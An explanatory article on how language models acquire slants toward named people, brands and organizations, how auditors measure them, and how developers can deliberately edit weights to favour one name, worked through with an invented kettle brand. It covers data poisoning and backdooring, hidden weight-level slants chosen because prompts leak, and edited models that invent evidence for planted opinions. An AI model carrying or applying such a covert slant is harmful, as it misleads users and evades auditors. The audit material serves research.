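# Steering a language model's sentiment toward named people, brands and organizations by changing its weights

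## How a model comes to speak well or badly of a name

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which fragment is likely to come next, adding one, and repeating. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about companies, politicians and products. Their answers sometimes show a slant, which is a consistent difference in how favourably a model treats an entity (a named person, brand, company, organization or state) that the facts about that entity do not explain. Slants can arise by accident, but a developer can also deliberately train one in for a single name while leaving the model's other answers mostly unchanged.

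Suppose a shopper asks an assistant whether electric kettles from Orvane, an invented brand, are worth the money, and the assistant calls Orvane a dependable choice with a loyal following. The shopper can't tell from the reply what led to the praise. It might come from text the model was trained on years ago, or from a later round of training. The shop that runs the assistant might have placed an instruction ahead of the conversation, or the assistant might have fetched three flattering web pages just before it answered.

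### What each stage of training adds

A model's weights hold what it has learned. They are numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next, and developers set them in stages.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over enormous quantities of web pages, books and code and adjusts the weights to make the words that come next in the text more probable. No one labels people, brands or organizations as good or bad at this stage. The weights come to reflect which words appear near each name and how often the name appears.

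How often a name appears in training text can by itself affect a model's answers. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models from scratch and asked them at intervals to compare two entities, such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models picked the name that had appeared more often in their training text. Later they picked by position in the question, and only after that by the right answer. When the researchers evened out how often each name appeared, the early preference for common names weakened. With ordinary text, the preference faded but did not disappear. Late in training, the models were still more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name. These were questions of fact, so the result concerns familiarity rather than praise.

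For a shopper who wants one name, though, familiarity can do the work of praise. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. One product carried a real brand name and the other nine carried names the researchers had made up. In 670 valid trials the models recommended the real brand every time, so an Orvane on that list would presumably have lost 670 times. But the advantage was shallow. By the researchers' interpolation, a rating about 0.075 stars higher gave the invented brand an even chance, and in a wider set of trials the product details explained 82.4% of the variation in ranking, against 1.2% for the brand. (The average hides a difference between models: Claude Sonnet switched to the slightly better-rated newcomer far less readily than the other two.)

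Pretraining text contains opinions. According to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), politically aligned material is 1.7 to 2.7 times as plentiful in pretraining text as in the data that developers use for later stages.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so the developer next trains it on requests paired with good answers, a stage called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) classified models' stances on contested political topics throughout this stage. The stances changed early and followed the examples. One small Llama model, trained on real conversations between people and an older chatbot, became much more neutral on immigration within about the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on a synthetic set of tasks barely moved toward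 neutrality and became more supportive of immigration. For Orvane, this stage probably decides whether the assistant tends to hedge or to endorse.

Preference training comes after that. People or other models compare two answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model toward the better one. In a common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), training reduces this quantity:

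$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it assigned before this stage, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Minimizing the expression raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The formula has no term for accuracy, politeness or brands, so the model can learn any feature that distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, including features nobody had in mind.

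That may explain an odd finding about brands in *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026), which questioned 102 models about 42 categories. The models mostly answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but mostly settled on Brooks when asked to recommend some and then pick one. The brand they usually picked differed from the one they usually named in 26 categories. Parikh then examined three open models whose developer had released a copy after every training stage. The pretrained versions already leaned toward the recommended brand when a sentence read like advice, and instruction tuning mostly did not change the picks. Preference training then raised the picked brand's share by 11 to 24 points, although the preferred answers in one dataset of 260,000 answer pairs named that brand only three times. Parikh suspects that the increase came from the models that judged the answers.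 In the one case with a single judge, GPT-4o, the picks moved about 8 points toward the brands GPT-4o recommends. This is a single-author preprint, the three models share much of their training recipe, and in one of them the picks in generated text moved only at a later stage.

Bhatia and colleagues found nearly the reverse for politics. Standard preference training rarely changed a stance, which they attribute to preferred and rejected answers that hardly differed in stance. Parikh's preference data likewise contained almost no brand comparisons, yet the brand picks changed. Both results can be right, because Bhatia's study measured free-form answers about immigration and Parikh's measured choices from a short list of brands. For a name like Orvane, it is safer to assume that either stage can shift the model's sentiment, and that searching the training data for the name will not turn up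 every cause.

### Four places where a slant can sit

A model's answer depends on more than its training. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) describe the position a model speaks from as a set of layers, from the training text through tuning and the system prompt to the application and the live conversation. Someone tracing the source of a slant can sort these layers into fewer groups, according to who can change them.

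| Where the slant sits | Who controls it | How long it lasts | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, and anyone who retrains a downloadable copy | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | No readable instruction, only a pattern in the answers and perhaps in the training data |
| System prompt | The developer and the business that deploys the model | Until one of them edits the text | A written instruction, usually hidden from users |
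| Retrieved web pages | Site owners and the search service that ranks them | While the page stays up and keeps its rank | Search logs, and links where the assistant shows them |
| Output filter | The operator of the service | Until the operator changes the rule | Missing, shortened or replaced answers |

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation. A retailer with a stake in Orvane could add a line telling the model to speak well of the brand's kettles. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy in which the developer's text outranks the deploying business's, which outranks the user's, and each party generally sees only its own text. Some providers also instruct the model to keep the prompt confidential, so the assistant's answers about its instructions are weak evidence of what they contain. When the researchers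 moved the same information about a demographic group from the user's message into the system prompt, the descriptions became more biased in all six commercial models they tested. A system prompt can also be changed quickly, and in 2025 edits to the one used by xAI's chatbot Grok altered its answers in public.

Retrieval means the assistant looks things up before answering. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) describes the usual sequence: the assistant searches the web, collects a small number of authoritative-looking pages, and writes a recommendation from them. Those pages can introduce a slant even if the weights and the prompt are unbiased. How much the pages matter seems to depend on the provider. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) found that 43 to 52% of the brands recommended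 by Anthropic's models appeared nowhere in the recorded searches or results, compared with 8 to 29% for OpenAI's. Those brands most likely came from the models' memory, but the team, all at a company called Unusual, did not log the full text of fetched pages and does not claim to have proved this. Parikh's spot check also suggests reliance on memory, since Claude Opus 5.5 answered brand questions in all 42 categories without once using the web search available to it.

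An output filter is a separate program that checks a finished or partial answer before the user reads it. It may use a word list or a second model. It can easily hide an unfavourable answer about Orvane, but it cannot supply a favourable one unless the operator lets it rewrite text.

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine can remove the system prompt, search tool and filter, and any slant that remains must come from the weights. A shopper using a hosted chatbot can't do this. Even someone with access to the weights will struggle to find the cause of the slant, because nobody can read a model's opinion of a brand from billions of numbers. If the training text is public, a researcher can at least look up the passages that mention the brand. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a pretraining corpus with every entity mention annotated for this purpose, but commercial developers seldom publish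 their training text.

### Ways of changing the weights

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It uses the same method as the original training and can change every weight.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small add-on. If $W$ is one of the model's large tables of weights, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536 if $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows. The add-on's owner can distribute it as a small separate file or merge it into the main weights, which leaves no separate part to inspect.

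Model editors skip most of the training. They search for the weights that carry one association, such as the link between a company and its founder, and compute a small change meant to alter only that link. A sentiment edit is likewise a small, targeted change to the weights, meant to alter only how a model speaks of one entity.

In data poisoning, someone changes a model indirectly by placing examples in its training data, and the developer trains on them without knowing they were planted. This is possible because developers outsource annotation and download public datasets, as Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*.

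Activation steering resembles these methods in its effects but leaves the weights alone. While a model processes a text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, which exist only for that text. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, recorded the activations for the word "Love" and for the word "Hate", subtracted one from the other, and added the difference while the model was processing something else:

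$$h' = h + c\,(h_{+} - h_{-})$$

where $h$ is the activation at one layer, $h_{+}$ and $h_{-}$ are the two recorded ones, and $c$ sets the strength. A sentence that began with hatred then continued as a declaration of love. Whoever runs the model has to add the vector every time, and once they stop, the old behaviour returns. The boundary is thinner than it sounds, since an operator who always added the same vector at every position could store it in the model as one more fixed term, and it would then travel with the file like any other weight.

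### Why choose the weights, and at what cost

One reason to put a slant in a model's weights is to hide it, since it then works without any visible instruction. Yan and colleagues note that a developer trying to sway the public would prefer this to tampering with the input, because prompts leak and reviewers can read logs.

A slant in a model's weights is also durable. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) put the same 250 questions to three systems in February and again in September 2026. Ranked by their share of the recommendations, the brands came out in almost exactly the same order both times (a rank correlation of 0.994). Two of the three systems answered without search. A business that builds a product on a slanted model gets the slant even if it writes a new system prompt, and so does everyone who downloads a copy.

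A trained-in leaning withstands contrary instructions better when it comes from an earlier stage of training than from a later one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on American survey answers to side with Republicans or Democrats, then told them in the prompt to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. When the first stage of training had created the leaning and the second had kept it, the instruction flipped 2% of answers in the Republican-leaning models and 14% in the Democratic-leaning ones. When the first stage had been balanced and the second had created the leaning, it flipped 10% and 39%. Smaller models trained on a slanted model's answers to ordinary tasks, including school mathematics, also picked up some of its political leaning. These results concern survey opinions and use a single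 8-billion-parameter model as the teacher, so sentiment toward a brand name might behave differently.

Changing the weights also has disadvantages. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in a minute and see the effect in the next conversation, whereas retraining needs data, computing time and new tests. Retraining can also affect more than its target. A prompt can mention only Orvane, but the leanings that Liu and colleagues trained in carried over to survey questions that the training had never covered. Turner and colleagues list damage to overall performance among the known side effects of naive fine-tuning and weight editing. One of Parikh's models, asked to choose a sauce, gave pesto a 5% probability after pretraining and 67% after preference training, a change the laboratory is unlikely to have intended.

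Undoing the change can be harder than making it. Liu and colleagues found that further supervised fine-tuning on balanced data brought every leaning model back to roughly even. Preference training on the same data left the models leaning almost as much as before, and some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance with any mixture of opinions. A developer who kept the earlier weights can go back to them, but this doesn't affect copies that other people have already downloaded.

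## Telling a slant from a fair judgement

An assistant that calls Orvane's kettles unreliable may have a slant against Orvane, or the kettles may be unreliable. A difference in treatment counts as a slant only if it is consistent and the facts don't explain it. A single gushing reply among twenty dull ones is therefore chance. A model that gushes about every kettle maker has no slant toward Orvane, because it treats all the names alike. And if Orvane's kettles do fail twice as often as other kettles, a model that reports this is accurate.

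OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) points out that bias can appear in an answer as one-sided framing or selective evidence even when each fact is correct.

### Things that resemble a slant

A slant toward a brand is hard to distinguish from the effect of its popularity in the training text. The preference for the real skincare brand in Chu and Hou's experiment fits the definition of a slant, since the facts favoured no brand over another, but another famous brand would probably have had the same advantage. To learn whether a model favours one brand in particular, rather than well-known brands in general, an auditor has to compare that brand with others of similar fame.

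A general political lean is a reaction to ideas more than to names. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A model with such a lean may criticize a conservative politician for her policies, and would criticize anyone else who held them. A test can separate this lean from a slant against the politician herself by keeping the policy and changing the name. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on parliamentary motions, then attributed the same motions to different parties. GPT-4o-mini showed a strong negative bias toward right-wing parties in all three countries studied, so part of its reaction was to the party's name rather than the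 proposal.

A slant toward a brand should persist when the user changes, whereas flattery depends on who is asking. If a model agrees warmly with a user who loves her Orvane kettle, it may not be warm about Orvane with a user who hates his. OpenAI's test scores flattery separately, as language that amplifies the stance in the user's message. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) checked for flattery by telling seven downloadable models the user's nationality before asking about a conflict between two countries. The answers often changed, but the net shift toward the user's own country was small, and statistically significant in only one model.

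### Four hard cases

Suppose Orvane recalls a kettle because the handle melts. A warning about that kettle is fair, and an answer about it that left out the recall would be too favorable. But mentioning the same recall shows a slant if the model brings it up when someone asks about Orvane's toasters and doesn't do the same for a rival with a similar recall.

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) gave models sentences that contained all the evidence needed to label them, and changed only the name. TEPCO, the Japanese power company, still scored 0.28 standard deviations below the average company. The researchers suggest the Fukushima nuclear disaster as a possible reason. The disaster justifies caution in answering a question about nuclear safety, but it has no bearing on whether a sentence describes good or bad service.

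A model's answers about an executive convicted of fraud should be compared with its answers about another executive convicted of a similar offence. If the model writes "fraud" about one and "legal difficulties" about the other, it has a slant. Putting an honest executive's name into a question about the conviction makes the question false, so any difference in the answers is little evidence of a slant. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) acknowledge in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* that some changes of name should change the sentiment score, as when a man is compared to Hitler instead of Gandhi.

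Slant is harder to detect from the outside when a model favors a market leader that also makes the best product. A model that recommends that product nine times in ten may be giving good advice. An auditor can test this by changing the facts in the question, such as by lowering the product's rating, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. In Chu and Hou's experiment, the recommendations mostly changed.

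An auditor can't use zero on a sentiment scale as the baseline, because a fair account of some people would score below it. A flat account of a dictator who killed his opponents, for example, might score near zero. If the model describes the killings of comparable rulers but mentions only this one's years in office and new roads, its neutral answer is slanted in his favour. If it describes every dictator that flatly, a reader can object to the style, but the model isn't favouring this one.

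### The measures and what they miss

The usual first step is to compute a sentiment score by asking open questions about the entity and having a classifier, a model or a person rate how favourable each answer is. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate a small model's answers before they altered the model, and it rated 82.5% of the answers about Joe Biden and 35.5% of those about abortion as positive. Neither figure alone is enough to establish a slant. The scores also depend on the questions, since almost any model will answer positively when asked to introduce Biden's key achievements.

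Scorers can also miss sentiment in sentences that don't refer to the entity by name or pronoun. "The lid cracks within a month" is bad news for Orvane even though it never mentions the company. *Entity-Level Sentiment* (2024) found that adding sentences about related things to those that name the entity or use a pronoun for it improved the match with human labels by 3.7 percentage points.

Swapping one name for another in the same question avoids much of this problem because the rest of the wording stays fixed. Abboud and colleagues described a violation of international law by one country against another, then exchanged the two countries. A judging model scored how unevenly the two answers treated them, from 0 to 15. All seven models treated countries in tension or conflict more unevenly than fictional or uncontested pairs. But the answers also differed substantially when the team reworded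 only the opening sentence. Exchanging the countries added 1.24 points to that difference for contested pairs and 0.57 for fictional or uncontested ones. Without the rewording comparison, a swap test would count ordinary variation as slant.

A forced choice between two names is easy to score but tends to exaggerate a model's preferences. A model that only slightly prefers Orvane may pick it every time, which looks the same as a strong preference. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, add that forced multiple-choice formats can misrepresent how a model behaves in ordinary use.

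A brand's share of recommendations, meaning how often it appears when people ask what to buy, is closer to what a company would pay for. But this share depends on quality and fame as well as slant, and it ignores tone, so a model could list Orvane in every answer as the cheap fallback. The wording of the request also matters. Parikh's models named one running shoe but recommended another.

An average over only the answered questions leaves out refusals. In the country experiment, one Qwen model rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of contested pairs. Its unevenness score of 4.96 fell to 3.56 without the refusals and to 3.27 without the rejected premises. OpenAI's larger open model came out as the most even-handed of the seven partly because it often declined to answer at all, and refusing both sides creates no difference between them.

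Omission is the hardest kind of slant to catch, because a scorer who reads only the answer cannot see what it leaves out. An auditor needs to list the relevant facts in advance, then count how often each one appears in answers about Orvane and about comparable firms. OpenAI's evaluation has a related category, asymmetric coverage, for answers that leave out a legitimate perspective. The company reports that this is one of the three most common forms of political bias in its own models.

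### The difference formula

The measures can share one calculation. Let $\bar{s}(e)$ be the mean score of a model's answers about entity $e$, and let $M$ be a set of matched entities, which resemble $e$ in the respects that ought to affect the answers. The slant toward $e$ is

$$S(e)=\bar{s}(e)-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\bar{s}(m)$$

and the effect of an edit is the change in that difference:

$$\Delta(e)=S_{\text{after}}(e)-S_{\text{before}}(e)$$

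The mean for the matched entities stands in for the score that the facts would justify, which nobody can observe directly.

In this invented example, scores range from −1 to +1. Before an edit, answers about Orvane average 0.10 and answers about matched kettle makers average 0.12, so the slant is −0.02. After the edit, the averages are 0.45 and 0.14, so the slant is 0.31. The effect of the edit is 0.31 − (−0.02) = 0.33.

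Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, use a simpler measure, the score after fine-tuning minus the score before, with no matched entity. For Orvane that would give 0.35, nearly the same as the formula above. But if the retraining had made the model more positive about kettle makers in general, and the matched firms had also risen to 0.40, the simpler measure would still give 0.35, while the formula would give only 0.07.

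### No two entities are perfectly matched

Orvane's rivals differ from it in price, age, size and the quality of their kettles, and an auditor must choose which to include in the comparison. That choice can create a slant or hide one. If the auditor had picked premium brands with an average of 0.20, Orvane's starting slant would have been −0.10 instead of −0.02, even though the model's answers about Orvane would have been the same.

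The effect of an edit is sturdier. If the premium brands also rise by 0.02, the slant goes from −0.10 to 0.23, and the effect is 0.33 again. A mismatch that stays constant cancels out. (It does not cancel if the edit itself changes what the model says about the rivals.)

Comparing an entity with a large population avoids the need to pick rivals by hand. In their company audit, Elbouanani and colleagues measured each of 1,200 companies against the average of all of them. Google scored +0.82 and PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, scored −0.59. These scores always average zero, so they cannot show whether a model is too favourable to companies in general. The researchers accept that the differences may reflect something like knowledge of the world rather than unfairness. Opposite leanings can also offset each other in a single total. Financial companies scored above average when the task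 concerned service quality (0.103) and below average when it concerned regulatory breaches (−0.139).

Invented names can also serve as a comparison, since a model has no training data about them. They are useful for checking random variation, but they are a poor match for a well-known brand because the comparison would also include the effects of being well known.

### How reliable the scorers are

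The name may also affect the person or model scoring the answers. Prabhakaran and colleagues put the names of controversial public figures into online comments and ran a sentiment classifier on them. "I hate Katy Perry" scored −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" scored −0.60. Across whole collections of comments, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring name in the same sentence averaged 0.36 to 0.42, more than the invented effect for Orvane. But that gap compares the two most extreme names, and the standard deviation across names was only 0.07 to 0.08.

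Language models that score sentiment can still be swayed by the name in a sentence. Elbouanani and colleagues put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 news sentences and asked seven models to label the sentiment in six languages. In all 42 combinations of model and language, some labels changed with the name. The larger models were more accurate but had stronger biases. Replacing the real names with plausible fictional ones made the labels more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate, so hiding the real name before scoring looks like a sensible precaution.

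Yet hiding the country names made little difference for Abboud and colleagues. The scores their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gave with the names hidden agreed with its ordinary scores almost as well as those from a repeat run with the names visible (0.97 against 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement). This may be because their judge compared two long answers and had to support each score with quotations, while the models in the politician study labelled a single, often subtle, sentence.

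The judge agreed fairly well with people. On randomly drawn pairs, agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance, compared with 0.81 between the two human annotators. It fell to 0.50 on the full set, half of which the team had picked for maximal disagreement. A second judging model gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher on the 15-point scale but ranked the models in nearly the same order. Comparing scores from different judges is therefore risky, even when the judges agree on which model is worse.

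Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. This shows consistency, but two models trained on much the same text could agree because they share a preference. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, unlike Claude, sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was a bland remark that the issue is complex.

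Fame may affect judges as well. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a bias in which a judge rates identical content differently when it carries a well-known model's name instead of an anonymous label. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that current judges score the same text differently depending on a label in its filename. The share of that effect that persisted across documents was 57% for Sol, 62% for Argon and 19% for Sonnet. Asking more questions should average out the rest but not the persistent share. These labels named a supposed author, not the subject of the text, so it's a guess that a brand name would work the same way. A judge with no bias about Orvane could still mislead, because an edit might change the length and emotional tone of the model's answers, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists both among the things known to sway judging models.

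A judge's constant bias in favor of a name would cancel out of $\Delta$, just as a constant mismatch does, but the bias may vary with the text. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that names shifted a toxicity classifier's score more in sentences that were less toxic to begin with (a correlation of −0.48). If sentiment judges behave similarly, their bias in favor of Orvane could grow or shrink as the edit changes the tone of the answers, and some of it would remain in the measured effect.

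### Whether a neutral baseline exists

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that there is no neutral point to measure from. The moderate position between left and right is itself a political position. Declining to take sides favours whichever side is already stronger. Presenting every view equally can make a weak claim look as credible as a well-supported one. The point about declining to take sides could also apply to brands, since an assistant that refuses to compare kettles would leave the market leader ahead.

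Anthropic, which tests its models for political bias, writes that there is no agreed definition of such bias and that hardly any model would count as even-handed if judged by enough criteria. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wanted, and even those did not get a perfect score from its own grader.

Fisher and colleagues still see a point in measurement. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and one of the approximations they propose requires only that a model give about the same answer when the details accompanying a request change. Testing for this doesn't require a neutral point. Neither does comparing a model before and after its weights are changed, because a constant bias in the measure doesn't affect the difference between the two scores.

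This reply seems right for deliberate edits, where somebody has the earlier model and can ask it the same questions. It helps less with a finished assistant that has no known earlier version, because an auditor can then only compare names with each other. Consistency between names is a weak standard, since a model that overpraises every company on the list will pass. The size of a change also doesn't show whether it was an improvement. If the original model had been repeating a false rumour about Orvane's kettles that didn't involve the matched firms, part of the 0.33 would be the removal of a slant. Someone would have to check the facts about the kettles to know how much.

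## Changing a model's sentiment toward one name on purpose

Suppose a developer wants to make all of its assistant's answers about Orvane more favourable and leave its other answers unchanged. The developer has the weights, the means to train them, and the old model for comparison. In 2022, researchers built a test of this task using a small chatbot and topics such as bananas and vaccines.

### The ConvSent test

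Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, created ConvSent to measure whether an editing method can change a dialogue model's sentiment on one topic without affecting its answers on others. The topics are 15,000 entities from a question-answering dataset and 989 noun phrases generated by GPT-3, such as "ghost hunting". For each topic, a 3-billion-weight version of the chatbot BlenderBot generated ten opinions meant to be positive and ten meant to be negative. The chatbot did not always produce the requested sentiment, so the team relabeled the opinions with a separate classifier.

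They edited a much smaller BlenderBot with 90 million weights. Each edit description gave only a topic and the word "positive" or "negative", and the test questions asked what the model thought of the topic.

Nobody had to grade the edited model's answers, because the score uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the stored opinions:

$$\text{success}=\sigma(\ell^{+}-\ell^{-})\times\min\left(1,\ e^{\,\ell^{+}-\ell^{+}_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

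Here $\ell^{+}$ is the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of the opinions with the intended sentiment, $\ell^{-}$ is the same average for the opposite opinions, and $\ell^{+}_{\text{old}}$ is the unedited model's value of $\ell^{+}$. The first factor is 0.5 if the model has no preference and approaches 1 as its preference for the intended opinions grows. The second factor falls below 1 if the edit has made even the intended opinions less likely, as happens when a model drifts off topic or starts producing nonsense.

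To measure side effects, the team compared the old and new models' predictions on questions about other topics. They called the difference drawdown, and a drawdown of zero means that these predictions did not change.

Averaging per token makes the success score strict, so a middling score doesn't prove that a model's answers stayed the same. If the intended opinions gain an advantage of 0.5 per token, the first factor is only 0.62. But over a 20-token opinion that advantage adds up to 10, which makes the favourable opinion about 22,000 times as probable as an unfavourable one of the same length.

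Two of the editors in the comparison change the weights. MEND, which trains a second network to turn an example into a weight change, scored 0.494. Editable neural networks (ENN), which prepare a model in advance so that brief training can alter it, scored 0.502. Both scores are about what a model with no preference would get. Both editors changed the model's answers on other topics, with drawdowns of 2.149 for MEND and 3.546 for ENN.

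The team's own method, SERAC, scored 0.991 with a drawdown of zero, but it does not change the model's weights. It stores each edit in a memory, and a classifier checks whether a new question concerns one of them. If so, a second small model writes the answer from the question and the stored description. Otherwise the original model answers as before, which largely explains the lack of side effects. If a developer used SERAC for Orvane, the slant would be in a separate program, and someone who downloaded only the model's weights would not get it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a copy of the model to imitate the whole system, which would put the edits into the copy's weights, but they did not test this.

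In the sample answers, the small chatbot was almost always hostile to vaccines before the edit. After an edit toward a positive view, it called them great and in one reply mentioned vaccinating "my kids". In several replies it also asked whether the user had a positive or negative opinion, apparently echoing the wording of the edit. Mitchell and colleagues warn that oppressive governments could require companies to edit chatbots to produce propaganda on chosen topics.

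ConvSent left out ordinary fine-tuning, which a developer would probably try first. The team considered it inapplicable because a description such as "positive about bananas" contains no answer to train on. This is a limit of the test's format, since a developer can always supply the answers. The comparison included a version that retrieved the stored description and gave it to the original model as part of the input. It scored 0.506, but a chatbot with 90 million weights follows instructions poorly, and a current assistant would probably do much better.

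### Why fact editors struggle with attitudes

Most methods for editing weights were designed for facts. They treat part of the model as a lookup table, in which a key stands for something like "the city where Orvane was founded" and a value leads the model to name that city. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, write the objective of one widely used editor, MEMIT, as

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lambda\,\lVert \hat W K_0-WK_0\rVert^2+\lVert \hat W K_E-V_E\rVert^2$$

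where $W$ is the old table of weights and $\hat W$ the new one. $K_0$ contains keys whose outputs should stay the same, while $K_E$ and $V_E$ contain the keys to edit and their new values. The number $\lambda$ sets how much preserving the old outputs counts against fitting the new ones. An older editor, ROME, handles one fact at a time and requires an exact fit to it.

The method needs a definite target value for each key. A founding city provides one, but a favourable view of Orvane doesn't. A warm answer might begin "They're solid", "Mine has lasted six years" or "I'd pay the extra", and hardly any of these opening words are favourable in themselves. The attitude also has to appear when someone asks for wedding present ideas or complains about a slow kettle, and those prompts involve different keys. Unfavourable answers, which are just as varied, also have to become rarer.

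*Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows how an edit can change the first sentence of a model's answer but not the rest. The researchers tried to reverse what Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B reported about politicians' documented positions, using a benchmark of 2,178 positions from 261 US public figures. A judging model scored each answer 0 if the edit had failed, 1 if the answer stated the new position without good support, and 2 if it stated the new position with consistent evidence.

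ROME averaged 0.99 on Llama and 1.30 on Mistral. Low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on, averaged 1.00 and 1.09. These edits mostly changed the main claim but not the supporting details. One edited Mistral model generated a claim that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, then described an assault weapons ban she had helped write. Similarly, an assistant edited to favor Orvane might call one of its kettles dependable and then mention that the lid cracks within a month.

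The edits were also less effective when a model had to reason before answering. The ROME-edited Llama picked the new position 94.5% of the time on multiple-choice questions, but only 33.0% of the time when it had to analyse the evidence first. With low-rank adaptation, the rate fell from 60.6% to 1.0%. Both methods also severely damaged Llama's answers about the same person's other positions, where its average score fell from 1.73 out of 2 to 0.08 after the ROME edit and 0.04 after low-rank adaptation.

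These results concern a model's statements about somebody else's views, so they are only indirect evidence about its own sentiment. They probably make the task look harder than it is, because each edit had to contradict a fact the model had already learned. A variant developed by the same team largely removed the mismatch between statement and evidence. The edited models then often gave invented evidence, which suggests that a model trained to praise Orvane might also make up reasons for the praise.

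### Fine-tuning for one attitude

A developer can change a model's sentiment toward Orvane by fine-tuning it on questions about Orvane paired with answers in the intended tone. The answers can differ in everything except their attitude. Training on many such examples makes whatever the answers share more likely, even when the model answers questions that were not among the examples.

By itself this has no reason to stop at Orvane. The cheapest way to make praise of one kettle maker more probable may be to make praise of everything more probable. The developer can discourage this by adding a second term, which compares the new model with the old one on unrelated text:

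$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}D\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid u_j)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid u_j)\big)$$

The first term is the loss on $N$ examples about Orvane, where $x_i$ is a question and $y_i$ is the intended answer. It is large when the new model $\pi_\theta$ considers those answers improbable. In the second term, each $u_j$ is one of $K$ passages that have nothing to do with Orvane, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's predictions for the next word have moved from the old model's:

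$$D=\sum_{w}\pi_{\text{old}}(w)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(w)}{\pi_\theta(w)}$$

The sum covers every possible next word $w$. Suppose that at some point in a tea recipe the old model gives "boil" a probability of 90% and "heat" 10%. The divergence is about 0.01 if the new model gives them 85% and 15%, and about 0.37 if it gives them 50% each. ConvSent's drawdown is the same quantity, measured after the edit instead of during training.

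The weight $\lambda$ sets the price of changing unrelated answers. Imagine three possible models. The first has learned to praise Orvane thoroughly, with a loss of 0.5 on the Orvane examples, but its unrelated predictions have moved by 0.37. The second has learned the praise a little less well, with a loss of 0.9, and has moved by only 0.01. The third is the old model, with a loss of 3.0 and no movement. Training looks for the lowest total:

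| $\lambda$ | Praises Orvane, careless elsewhere | Praises Orvane, careful elsewhere | Old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.54** | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 4.20 | **1.00** | 3.00 |
| 1,000 | 370.50 | 10.90 | **3.00** |

If $\lambda$ is too small, training produces the careless model, which may praise toasters too heavily or write worse recipes. If $\lambda$ is too large, the penalty for even a slight change elsewhere outweighs the reward for praise, so the model stays as it was. The useful range between these depends on the model and the examples, and the developer has to find it by testing. There may be no useful range if the model can't represent the new attitude without disturbing something else.

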